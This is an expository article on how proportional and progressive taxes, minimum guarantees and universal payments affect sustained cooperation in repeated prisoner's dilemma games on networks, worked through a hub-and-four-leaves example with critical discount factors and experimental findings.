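# Redistributive taxes and minimum guarantees as means of sustaining cooperation in games on networks

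## Repeated games, networks, taxes and guarantees

A redistributive tax takes income from some members of a group and gives it to others. A minimum guarantee tops up the income of anyone who falls below a set floor. Governments use both to reduce poverty and inequality, but researchers in game theory and computer science have also studied how they affect cooperation. They study groups of self-interested players who each interact repeatedly with a few others and can earn more in the short run by exploiting a partner than by cooperating. These transfers change what a player gains by exploiting others and what it loses when they stop cooperating with it, so they can either help sustain cooperation or help undermine it.

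### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The usual model of the temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting always pays the individual more, although both do better if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in succession in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name, about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs that Robert Axelrod used in 1984, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

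| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

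Repetition changes players' incentives because others can respond to a defection in later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. A player who earns 3 in every round values the whole stream at 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is 6 if δ is 0.5 and 30 if δ is 0.9.

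The game must have no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the end, they will defect in it, since nothing follows. Cooperation in round 99 then buys nothing either, and the argument runs back to the first round. (Real people do not reason this way. They play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.)

In an open-ended game, two players can both adopt the GRIM strategy, which is to cooperate as long as both have always cooperated and to defect forever after any defection. A player who defects against GRIM earns 5 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The 1 is the punishment payoff, which is what a player earns per round after its partner has stopped cooperating. A patient enough player therefore does better by cooperating. The critical discount factor is the lowest discount factor at which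 cooperation is an equilibrium, so a lower value means that cooperation is easier to sustain.

Nash equilibrium is too weak a test for strategies that rest on threats, because it doesn't require that a player would want to carry out the threat. Two patient players are in a Nash equilibrium if both use Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. But if one of them defects once by mistake, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. The retaliator earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. Forgiving the mistake would have earned it 3 in every round, worth 30, so it would rather forgive and its threat is empty.

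In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes such cases. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows the plan. GRIM meets this requirement when the players are patient enough. Once both are defecting for good, a player who alone went back to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1.

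Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who defect in every round, whatever has happened before, are also in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The "folk theorem" of repeated games implies that, for any fraction of rounds, some equilibrium has sufficiently patient players cooperating in exactly that fraction. Calculating that a tax "sustains" cooperation therefore establishes that cooperating players would have no reason to stop, but not that they would start.

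### Players on a network

A network shows who plays with whom. *Smale Strategies for Network Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2015) places the players at the vertices of a graph, where they play only with their neighbours. Every link runs both ways, and a chain of links connects any two players. Each link has its own payoffs, and a player's income is the sum of its earnings on all its links.

Models differ in what players can observe and in whether they can treat neighbours differently. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), each player observes only its neighbours' actions but can send them free messages. In *Collaboration in Social Networks* (2011), a player must treat all its neighbours alike, so it cannot withdraw cooperation from one cheat without also hurting neighbours who did nothing wrong.

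Most of the effects of taxes and guarantees appear even in a very small network. One player, the hub, is linked to four others, the leaves, who are linked only to the hub. Each link is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The hub chooses separately on each link, so it can cooperate with three leaves and defect against the fourth. Incomes per round are as follows.

| Situation | Hub | Leaves | Total |
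|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 each | 24 |
| Everyone defects | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 each | 8 |
| Hub defects on all links, leaves cooperate | 4 × 5 = 20 | 0 each | 20 |
| Hub defects against one leaf, all else cooperation | 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 | 0 for that leaf, 3 for the others | 23 |
| One leaf defects, all else cooperation | 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 for that leaf, 3 for the others | 23 |

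The hub earns four times as much as a leaf whether everyone cooperates or everyone defects, because it has more links.

### Players who calculate and players who copy

The literature uses two models of the player, and *Prisoner's Dilemma on Graphs with Large Girth* (2011) mentions both. In the first, as in the repeated games just described, players weigh present gains against future losses, and the analyst looks for an equilibrium. In the second, called imitation dynamics, players copy neighbours with higher payoffs, and the analyst tracks which behaviour spreads. In that paper's imitation model, cooperators cluster together and help each other when the network's girth (the length of its shortest loop) is relatively large.

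In *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Pinheiro and Santos (2018) combined imitation with a tax. Their agents have no memory, and each one either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. From time to time an agent i compares its income f_i with the income f_j of a neighbour, and adopts the neighbour's behaviour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(f_j − f_i))), where β sets how sharply agents respond to differences in income. At β = 1 an agent copies a neighbour who earns 1 more with probability 0.73, and a neighbour who earns 1 less with probability 0.27.

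Copying can favour cooperation without any punishment. Suppose the five players in the small network treat all their neighbours alike and always copy a neighbour who earns more. If the hub and two leaves cooperate, the hub earns 2 × 3 = 6 and each defecting leaf earns 5, so the two defectors switch to cooperation. If three leaves defect, the hub earns only 3 against their 5, so it switches to defection and the last cooperative leaf follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes something similar on a grid where each player has four neighbours. At a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a defector sees a cooperator earning 3 × 3 + 0 = 9, while the best-paid defector it can see gets 3 × 1 + 5 = 8, so it switches to cooperation and the border moves.

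A forward-looking leaf would ignore the hub's income and compare its own 3 a round from cooperating with a single 5 followed by 1 a round from defecting. A tax therefore affects a forward-looking player by changing what it expects from defecting, and an imitator by changing which neighbour looks worth copying. Because of this difference, a scheme that works on one kind of player needs to be tested separately on the other.

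### Taxes, guarantees and universal payments

A proportional tax takes the same share of every income. At 25 percent, with everyone cooperating, the hub pays 3 and each leaf 0.75, which raises 6 in all. A progressive tax takes a larger share of higher incomes, and the simplest kind taxes only income above a threshold. Pinheiro and Santos call the income above the threshold the surplus and tax a fixed fraction of it. With a threshold of 4 and a rate of 50 percent, the hub pays half of 12 − 4, which is 4, or a third of its income, and the leaves pay nothing.

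Pinheiro and Santos divide each taxpayer's tax among a set of other players, called its beneficiary set. If the hub's beneficiary set is its four leaves, its tax of 4 gives each leaf 1, and incomes become 8 for the hub and 4 for each leaf. A universal payment instead gives every player the same sum, whatever they earn. The hub's tax would then pay 0.8 to each of the five players, leaving the hub with 8.8 and each leaf with 3.8.

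A minimum guarantee pays only players whose income falls below the floor. A floor of 2 costs nothing as long as everyone cooperates, because the leaves earn 3. If cooperation breaks down, the leaves earn their punishment payoff of 1 and the guarantee adds another 1.

People use the term "universal basic income" loosely in public debate. The IMF's *What Is Universal Basic Income* (2018) notes that the label is applied to very different programmes, including payments to a selected group of unemployed people in Finland and twelve years of transfers to adults in Kenya. Widerquist describes basic income as uniform with respect to income, meaning that it has no means test.

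A universal payment differs from a guarantee, but less than it seems to, because the payment needs funding. UBI Lab Network's *What is a Minimum Income Guarantee*, from a group that campaigns for basic income, points out that a richer recipient pays part of the money back through income tax. In the small network, the 25 percent proportional tax would fund a universal payment of 6/5 = 1.2. The hub would pay 3 and receive 1.2, a net loss of 1.8, while each leaf would pay 0.75 and receive 1.2, a net gain of 0.45. Like a means test, the tax limits the net benefit to the poorer players.

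To last, any such scheme must pay out no more than it collects (budget balance) and leave each player at least as well off as they would be outside it (the participation constraint). The floor of 2 violates budget balance if the threshold tax is its only source of money, because when everyone defects the leaves need 4 in total, while the hub earns exactly 4 and a tax on income above 4 raises nothing. A hub that keeps 8 after tax does better by staying if cooperation would otherwise collapse and leave it with 4. If the leaves would cooperate anyway, it could earn 12 outside the scheme and would prefer to leave.

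### Choosing the rules and choosing the aim

Mechanism design studies which rules lead self-interested players to a chosen outcome. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), on the award to Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, traces the field to Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to each set of messages. Private information makes such rules hard to design. A seller has reason to overstate what a piano is worth to her and a buyer to understate it, and Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can bring about every sale that would benefit both. Rules are incentive compatible when honest reporting serves each participant's own interest. For a tax on a network, the designer picks the rate, the threshold, the floor and the recipients,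 and must allow for players who want to hide what they earned or who cheated whom. A good mechanism may also have bad equilibria besides the intended one, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as the study of how to combine individual votes, preferences or levels of welfare into a collective decision. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority preferences can form a cycle, and this can happen with taxes. Suppose one voter ranks no tax above a low tax above a high one, another ranks low above high above none, and a third ranks high above none above low. Majorities then prefer none to low, low to high, and high to none. Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of turning the preferences of two or more people over three or more options into a collective ranking satisfies five conditions that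 each look reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists distributions of income as an example of such options.

People who argue for a tax or a guarantee may want it to reduce inequality, raise total income or make cooperation stable, and these aims are easy to confuse. In the small network, if everyone defects and the players divide their total income of 8 equally, each has 1.6. Incomes are then perfectly equal, but total income is the lowest possible. Full cooperation without transfers triples total income to 24 but widens the gap between the hub and a leaf from 0 to 9. A transfer does not itself add to total income, which rises only if the transfer changes how people play.

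A high total also does not show that cooperation is stable. Five players who all cooperate in one round earn 24 in total, even if each would gain by defecting in the next. Steady cooperation does not always produce the highest total either. If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

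Pinheiro and Santos measured cooperation by the share of cooperators at the end of each simulation, and inequality by comparing the variance of incomes after redistribution with the variance before it. At high tax rates and thresholds, the variance fell to as little as 7 percent of its original value. Cooperators already dominated the population in which they measured this, so the figure shows how much the tax reduced income inequality but isn't evidence that the tax made anyone cooperate.

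## Testing whether cooperation holds without transfers

A designer should first check whether players would cooperate without transfers, because if they would, no tax is needed to sustain cooperation.

### The critical discount factor

Take one link on which both players use GRIM. Cooperating in every round is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperation pays if

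R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.5 the two options are worth the same, 6 each. At δ = 0.75 cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 8.

A leaf has one link, so its critical discount factor is 1/2. If the hub cheats all four leaves, it earns 20 in that round and 4 in every later one, instead of 12 in every round. This is unprofitable if δ ≥ (20 − 12)/(20 − 4) = 8/16 = 1/2. If it cheats only one leaf, it earns 14 and then 10, and the threshold is again (14 − 12)/(14 − 10) = 1/2. Extra links raise the gain from cheating and the later loss in the same proportion, so the hub has the same critical discount factor as a leaf, even though it earns four times as much.

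No other punishment can sustain cooperation when δ is below 1/2, because a player can always secure 1 a round on a link by defecting. Milder punishments require a higher δ. If both players defect for two rounds after a cheat and then resume cooperating, the cheat gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so cooperation needs δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62. A designer who expects mistakes may want to use this higher threshold, since cooperation under GRIM never recovers from one.

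### Getting cooperation started

This test leaves open whether a player is better off cooperating at the start, which depends on whom the player expects to meet. Suppose some players use GRIM, which punishes a defection permanently, and the rest always defect. At δ = 0.75, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 4, of which 3 comes after the first round. The row player's payoffs for the whole game are then as follows.

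| | Partner punishes permanently | Partner defects permanently |
|---|---|---|
| **Punish permanently** | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| **Defect permanently** | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

At δ = 0.75, if a share p of possible partners are permanent punishers, joining them is at least as good as defecting permanently when 12p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 8p + 4(1 − p), or p ≥ 20 percent. For any δ above 1/2, the critical share is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), which is 50 percent at δ = 0.6 and about 6 percent at δ = 0.9. A hub with one cooperative leaf among its four (25 percent) is just above the critical share at δ = 0.75. Punishing permanently on every link is worth 12 + 3 × 3 = 21 to the hub, while defecting permanently is worth 8 + 3 × 4 = 20.

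### Who sees a defection

Both calculations assume that the victim notices cheating at once. If a leaf could cheat for two rounds before the hub noticed, it would collect 5 in each round, and cooperation would need δ² ≥ 1/2, or δ ≥ 0.71.

Letting every leaf know how the hub treated the others does not make cooperation easier to sustain when the links are identical. A hub that expects all four leaves to retaliate will cheat all four at once, so cooperation still needs δ ≥ 1/2, as above. The information can help when links differ. Suppose the hub's temptation payoff on one link is 7, with everything else unchanged. If only the cheated leaf retaliates, cooperation on that link needs δ ≥ (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or about 0.67. If all the leaves retaliate, the hub's best deviation earns 7 + 15 = 22 and then 4 a round, so cooperation needs only δ ≥ (22 − 12)/(22 − 4), or about 0.56. The threshold is lower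 because a hub that cheats on the fourth link also loses future cooperation on the three ordinary links.

The leaves have no links with one another, so they would need a public record or some other source to learn that the hub had cheated another leaf. Delay weakens the threat. If the news took one round to arrive, the hub could cheat the tempting leaf first, for 7 + 9 = 16, and the other three a round later, for 1 + 15 = 16, before its income fell to 4 a round. The condition becomes 12/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 16δ + 4δ²/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ² ≥ 1/3, or δ ≥ 0.58.

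Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, worked out how much cooperation a group can sustain when players see only their neighbours' actions. One of his examples is a village school to which some households give money and others labour, and where nobody sees every contribution. Each player chooses how much to contribute, which benefits others but lowers the contributor's own immediate payoff. Simple permanent punishment, with no rewards, sustains the most cooperation that can hold regardless of what players know about who has watched whom. If all players are equally well watched, this maximum depends on how fast news of a defection spreads, measured by adding up the number of players who have heard by each round, with later rounds discounted.

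A similar count explains why Wolitzky finds that central players cooperate more. Suppose each player in the small network contributes to all the others and δ = 0.75. If the hub shirks, all four leaves stop contributing from the next round, and the discounted loss is 4 × 3 = 12 contributions. If a leaf shirks, the hub stops in the next round and the other leaves stop one round later, so the loss is 3 + 3 × 2.25 = 9.75. Because the hub has more to lose, it can sustain larger contributions. Adding links to a network spreads news of shirking faster and raises the cooperation that every player can sustain.

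Having more neighbours watching does not always lead to more punishment, however. In *Collaboration in Social Networks*, Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin show that some threats to punish are not credible when players must treat all neighbours alike. Contributing costs a player X and gives each neighbour 1. Suppose three players are all neighbours, X = 0.5, and each threatens to stop contributing if either of the others does. If one stops, the other two still earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each by continuing, but would earn nothing if they both stopped. They therefore continue, and the defector receives 2 without contributing. With X = 1.5, they would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so the threat is credible and all three can cooperate.

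In general, when players are very patient, each cooperator must have at least X but fewer than X + 1 mutual punishers. When X is below 1, that means exactly one, so cooperation forms in pairs. When X is high, cooperation needs large connected structures, and a single defection can end cooperation throughout them. On the hub and its four leaves, with X below 1 for everyone, only the hub and one leaf can sustain cooperation with each other, while the other three leaves free-ride. If helping four partners cost the hub 3.5, it would need all four leaves to keep it contributing, and one defecting leaf would end cooperation everywhere. The hub in the running example avoids both problems because it chooses separately on each link.

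### Players who copy their neighbours

Imitators respond differently to the number of neighbours. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues let each cooperator pay a cost c per neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit b. They found that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, is more likely to take over the population than it would be by chance alone when b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours.

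Their model removes one player at a time and lets the neighbours compete for the vacant place, with those with higher payoffs more likely to win. On average, a competing cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector. It therefore gains b more but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b > ck. The derivation assumes that the game has only a small influence on who wins and that the population is much larger than k. In simulations, the condition was necessary but not always sufficient.

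Whether cooperation has the advantage depends heavily on how players update. If a player may also keep its own behaviour, which is closer to ordinary copying, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. If instead a successful player is picked first and its behaviour then replaces a random neighbour's, cooperation never has the advantage. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends the analysis to networks with links of different strengths, replacing k with an "effective degree". It requires every player to have the same total link strength, which rules out the hub and its leaves.

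In the same game, players who calculate ahead have a critical discount factor of c/b, because T − R = c and T − P = b. With b/c = 3 and four neighbours, they can sustain cooperation at any δ above 1/3, while the rule for imitators fails. More neighbours do not make cooperation harder for calculating players, and Wolitzky's result is that extra links help them. For imitators extra neighbours are an obstacle. (The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 have no exact b/c, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.)

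When players imitate successful neighbours, cooperation can be easier to sustain if some players have many more links than others. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, simulated 10,000 players on several kinds of network. Cooperation did best on scale-free networks, where most players have few links and a handful have very many, especially when the best-connected players were linked to each other. A cooperator with many cooperative partners earns a high payoff, so its neighbours copy it.

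The result depends on adding up income over links. In the small network, defecting leaves copy a hub with two cooperative partners because its total income of 6 exceeds their 5. If players compared average income per link, nobody would copy the hub, which earns only 1.5 per link. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* argues that the costs of maintaining links have a similar effect. If each link costs each of its players h a round, the hub earns 6 − 4h and a defecting leaf earns 5 − h, so the hub stays ahead only if h is below 1/3.

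### Experiments with people

People have mostly not behaved as the imitation models predict. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses two experiments with more than 600 players each, one on a grid where everyone had four neighbours and the other on a network where the number of neighbours varied. Cooperation fell from about 60 percent to about 35 percent in both. According to Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018), who reanalysed 33 experiments in *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, players earned 7 from each cooperative neighbour if they cooperated, 10 if they defected, and nothing from defecting neighbours. The critical discount factor is therefore (10 − 7)/10 = 0.3, and the players did not know at first how long the game would last. Permanent punishment could probably have sustained full cooperation, but the players did not achieve it.

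Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) offer an explanation in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*. They simulated players who behaved as people had in an earlier experiment, instead of copying richer neighbours. Some always cooperated, some always defected, and "moody conditional cooperators" responded to how much cooperation they had received and to their own last move. With this mix, the network neither promoted nor inhibited cooperation compared with an unstructured population.

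Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, studied 400 people who played on a grid with either fixed or changing partners. They also note that cooperation in such experiments falls well short of what the models predict. The payoffs that Tsvetkova and colleagues give for an experiment of this size and design correspond to b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. The ratio b/c is therefore 3, less than the four neighbours each player had, so the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues would not have predicted cooperation there either.

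Rand, Nowak and colleagues did find in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) that cooperation stayed high and stable on fixed networks when its benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeded the number of neighbors, k. Cooperation decayed when b/c was no higher than k or when the experimenters reshuffled partners. The evidence is thus less contradictory than it first looks, but a designer shouldn't count on the network to sustain cooperation unless the benefit is several times the cost.

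### The inequality that cooperation brings

When everyone has the same number of links and plays the same way, everyone earns the same. On an uneven network, cooperation widens the income gap. In the small network, the hub earns 3 more than a leaf if everyone defects and 9 more if everyone cooperates. Whether this makes the group more unequal depends on the measure, because the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when incomes are equal and rises with inequality, is 0.3 in both cases. It is the sum of the income differences over all ordered pairs divided by 2 × 5² times the mean income, which gives 72/240 under cooperation and 24/80 under defection.

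A 2026 theoretical study in *Nature* by the evolutionary biologist Joshua Plotkin and his colleagues shows that cooperation tends to benefit the better connected, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service. The rule for dividing the gains affects both how willing people are to cooperate and how unequal their rewards become, and some rules increase cooperation by concentrating wealth. *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (2026) models players who all start with equal wealth. In the simulation, the wealth of persistent cooperators grows exponentially, while that of persistent defectors stays at its starting level.

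In experiments with people, the reanalysis by Tsvetkova and colleagues found more inequality in clustered networks than in random ones in 8 of 9 comparisons, and more with fixed partners than with reshuffled ones in 7 of 7. Inequality was also higher when players could pay to punish others in 10 of 11 comparisons, and poorer players punished more in all 11 treatments with punishment. These counts don't reflect the size of each effect, and many of the comparisons were not statistically significant. Players in most of the experiments also had equal numbers of partners, so the advantage of connection that Plotkin describes could have had little effect. Even so, the Gini coefficient reached 0.34 in one group, and more unequal groups were not systematically richer.

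Players may add to the inequality themselves. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 1,080 participants, in which people cooperated more with wealthier partners to keep those valuable connections. *Modeling Inequality in Complex Networks of Strategic Agents using Iterative Game-Theoretic Transactions* (Kejriwal and Luo, 2025) describes simulations of the prisoner's dilemma on three real networks, in which a "bank", acting as an outside authority, paid partners who both cooperated and charged partners who both defected. The bank often had unwanted effects on inequality, especially when its reserves were unlimited.

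### Unequal endowments and productivity

So far, players have differed only in their number of links. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, varied people's endowments and productivity. In their main two-player game, each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to contribute. The experimenters multiply each contribution by that player's productivity and split the result equally. A player with endowment e and productivity p, whose partner has e′ and p′, gives up e(1 − p/2) by contributing everything and gains e′p′/2 when its partner does. Its critical discount factor under permanent punishment is therefore e(2 − p)/(e′p′). The table lists this figure alongside what people contributed.

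| Treatment | Endowments | Productivity | Critical discount factors | Share contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 24, 24 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25, 0.25 | about 70% |
| Unequal productivity | 24, 24 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.08, 0.37 | about 70% |
| Aligned inequality | 36, 12 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23, 0.12 | about 70% |
| Unequal endowments | 36, 12 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75, 0.08 | significantly lower |
| Misaligned inequality | 36, 12 | 1.3, 1.9 | 1.11, 0.03 | about 55% |

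When a player's critical discount factor is above 1, no amount of patience can sustain full cooperation, and Wang and colleagues likewise found that full cooperation is an equilibrium in every treatment except misaligned inequality. People contributed least in the two treatments where one player's critical discount factor is highest. With 20 to 25 rounds to play, cooperation could probably be sustained even at a factor of 0.75, so the factor seems to indicate how hard cooperation is as well as whether it is possible. A preference for everyone contributing the same share of their endowment, which the experimenters include in their model, may explain part of the pattern.

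Levelling endowments can therefore make cooperation easier or harder to sustain. If both players are equally productive, moving from 36 and 12 to 24 each cuts the higher of their two critical discount factors from 0.75 to 0.25. If the richer player is also the more productive, the same move raises it from 0.23 to 0.37, because the less productive player now has more to gain by withholding. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019) derives this advantage of larger endowments for more productive players in groups of any size. Huebner (2024) confirms it, but shows that the endowments that make cooperation most resilient differ from those that make the group richest.

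The advantage also depends on returns that rise steadily with contributions. Wang and colleagues ran a second game in which each player received a fixed reward of 20 if contributions reached a threshold. In this game, unequal endowments lowered the group's surplus even when the richer player was more productive, because players had different ideas of a fair split and often missed or overshot the threshold. The same contrast appeared in groups of four.

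### When no transfer is needed

A designer can put these results together as four checks.

1. For each player, find the most profitable deviation, on one link or on several at once, and compute its critical discount factor from the actual payoffs. The highest figure in the group must be below the players' discount factor.
2. Check that victims notice a defection at once. If they take longer, recompute the figure with the extra rounds of gain.
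3. Estimate the share of players who will cooperate at the start and compare it with the critical share.
4. If players copy instead of calculating, simulate the copying from several starting points, including some where the best-connected player defects.

With δ = 0.75 and at least a fifth of partners expected to cooperate, the small network passes the first three checks, and players who calculate need no transfer to sustain cooperation. A designer might still tax the hub to narrow the gap between the hub's 12 and each leaf's 3, but should then test that the tax leaves the critical discount factor below 0.75. If the players copy instead, the network passes only when the hub and at least two leaves cooperate at the start. With δ = 0.4, the hub and the leaves both fail the first check, and a tax or guarantee would have to lower their critical discount factors from 0.5 to 0.4 or less.

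## Setting the tax schedule

Whether a tax can lower the critical discount factors of the hub and the leaves from 0.5 to 0.4 depends on how its rate varies with income. To isolate the effect of the schedule, suppose that the designer keeps the revenue, or spreads it over so many people that no player's own payment noticeably changes what it receives. (Paying the revenue to a taxpayer's own partners has further effects.)

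### Proportional taxes

A proportional tax at rate t multiplies every payoff by 1 − t. The critical discount factor becomes

(1 − t)(T − R) / [(1 − t)(T − P)] = (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

At 25 percent, a leaf keeps 3.75 from cheating, 2.25 from cooperating and 0.75 after cooperation breaks down, and (3.75 − 2.25)/(3.75 − 0.75) is again 1/2. The hub keeps 15, 9 and 3, which gives the same ratio. The tax reduces the gain from cheating and the later loss in the same proportion, so a higher rate doesn't help. At 100 percent, players have no reason to prefer one action to another.

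### Progressive taxes

Now suppose that the tax takes a share t of income above 3, which is what a leaf earns by cooperating. A cooperating leaf pays nothing, and neither does a leaf that earns its punishment payoff of 1. A leaf that cheats earns 5 and keeps 5 − 2t. Cooperation therefore needs

δ ≥ (5 − 2t − 3)/(5 − 2t − 1) = (2 − 2t)/(4 − 2t).

At a 50 percent tax rate, a leaf will cooperate if its discount factor is at least 1/3. A leaf with a discount factor of 0.4 will cooperate if the tax rate is at least one third.

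The best threshold for the leaf is its cooperative income, 3. At a 50 percent rate, a threshold of 2 gives a critical discount factor of 0.40, because the tax also falls on cooperators. A threshold of 4 gives 0.43, because the tax misses part of the gain from cheating. Thresholds of 1 or less, and of 5 or more, leave the factor at 1/2. However, a threshold of 3 raises no money from leaves while they cooperate.

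Cozzi (2005) shows in *A Note on Progressive Taxation and Cooperation* that marginally progressive taxation may help independent agents sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A tax is marginally progressive if it takes a larger share of each additional unit as income rises. Cozzi also suggests that a desire for more cooperation may affect political support for progressive taxes.

Let y(x) be what a player keeps from an income of x. Cheating gains y(T) − y(R) now and loses y(R) − y(P) in every later round, and the critical discount factor is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the per-round loss. The gain comes from higher incomes than the loss, so a marginally progressive tax takes a larger share of the gain and lowers the critical discount factor. This assumes that players value money linearly, that the tax depends on each round's income, and that the rate rises somewhere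 between P and T. A regressive schedule has the opposite effect. If the tax took half of the first 3 units and nothing above that, a leaf would keep 3.5 of T, 1.5 of R and 0.5 of P, and would need δ ≥ 2/3.

In competition policy, the same effect is a known danger because the cooperators are firms that collude to raise prices. Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, shows that firms can sustain any collusive agreement at a lower discount factor if each extra unit of profit is worth less to them than the last. Such firms put less weight on the gain from breaking the agreement and more on the losses from the ensuing price war. Spagnolo lists non-linear corporate taxes among the reasons firms might value profits in this way.

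Even when a tax makes cooperation an equilibrium, the equilibrium can be fragile because cooperation remains difficult to start. With δ = 0.4 and a 50 percent tax on payoffs above 3, a leaf facing a partner who punishes defection permanently gets 5 from cooperating and 4.67 from defecting permanently. Against a partner who always defects, it gets 0.67 from cooperating and 1.67 from defecting. The leaf therefore does better by cooperating only if it believes that at least 75 percent of possible partners will cooperate.

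### Why the hub escapes the tax

The hub's incomes from cheating every leaf (20), cooperating (12) and mutual defection (4) are all above the threshold of 3, so a 50 percent tax on income above the threshold halves the differences between them, just as a proportional tax would. The hub keeps 11.5, 7.5 and 3.5, and its critical discount factor is (11.5 − 7.5)/(11.5 − 3.5) = 1/2, the same as without a tax. When everyone cooperates, the hub pays 4.5 a round and the leaves pay nothing, but only the leaves have more reason to cooperate than before. A hub with a discount factor of 0.4 will still cheat, so cooperation fails.

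No single threshold on total income works well for both the hub and the leaves. If each leaf retaliates only when the hub has cheated it, the hub can cheat one leaf, earn 14 instead of 12, and then earn 10 a round. A threshold of 10 or less then leaves the hub's critical discount factor at 1/2. But a threshold of 5 or more never affects a leaf, which earns at most 5. Even if all the leaves retaliated together, only thresholds between 4 and 5 would lower the critical discount factor for both. With a 50 percent tax rate, a threshold of 4.5 would lower it only to 0.47 for the leaves and 0.48 for the hub.

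A tax rate that rises continuously with income would affect the hub without any threshold. If a player keeps only the square root of its income, a leaf's critical discount factor falls to 0.41. The hub's falls to 0.41 if all the leaves retaliate together, but only to 0.48 if they retaliate separately, because cheating a single leaf changes the hub's income too little to change the tax rate much. The taxes are also very high, at 42 percent of a cooperating leaf's income and 71 percent of the hub's.

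The hub's position resembles that of the richest player in *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025). In that model, players with unequal incomes each pay a share of their income, set by a norm, into a pool that the group divides equally. The richest player has the strongest incentive to stop paying, so if it cooperates, everyone does. If the income ranking never changes, the richest player cannot gain from the pool and will not pay, however patient it is. If the ranking sometimes changes, a norm that requires the rich to pay a larger share of their income can make cooperation harder to sustain as inequality rises.

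That last finding is consistent with Cozzi's because the two concern different payments. A player who defects stops paying its contribution under a norm, so the contribution gives it an incentive to defect. A tax that the player owes whatever it does adds no such incentive. If the hub could escape the tax by defecting, a heavier tax on it would work against cooperation.

### Scaling the threshold by the number of links

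The remedy is to give each player a tax-free allowance of 3 per link, which sets the hub's threshold at 12. If the hub cheats all four leaves, it earns 20 and keeps 16 after a 50 percent tax on the amount above the threshold. Its critical discount factor is then (16 − 12)/(16 − 4) = 1/3, the same as a leaf's.

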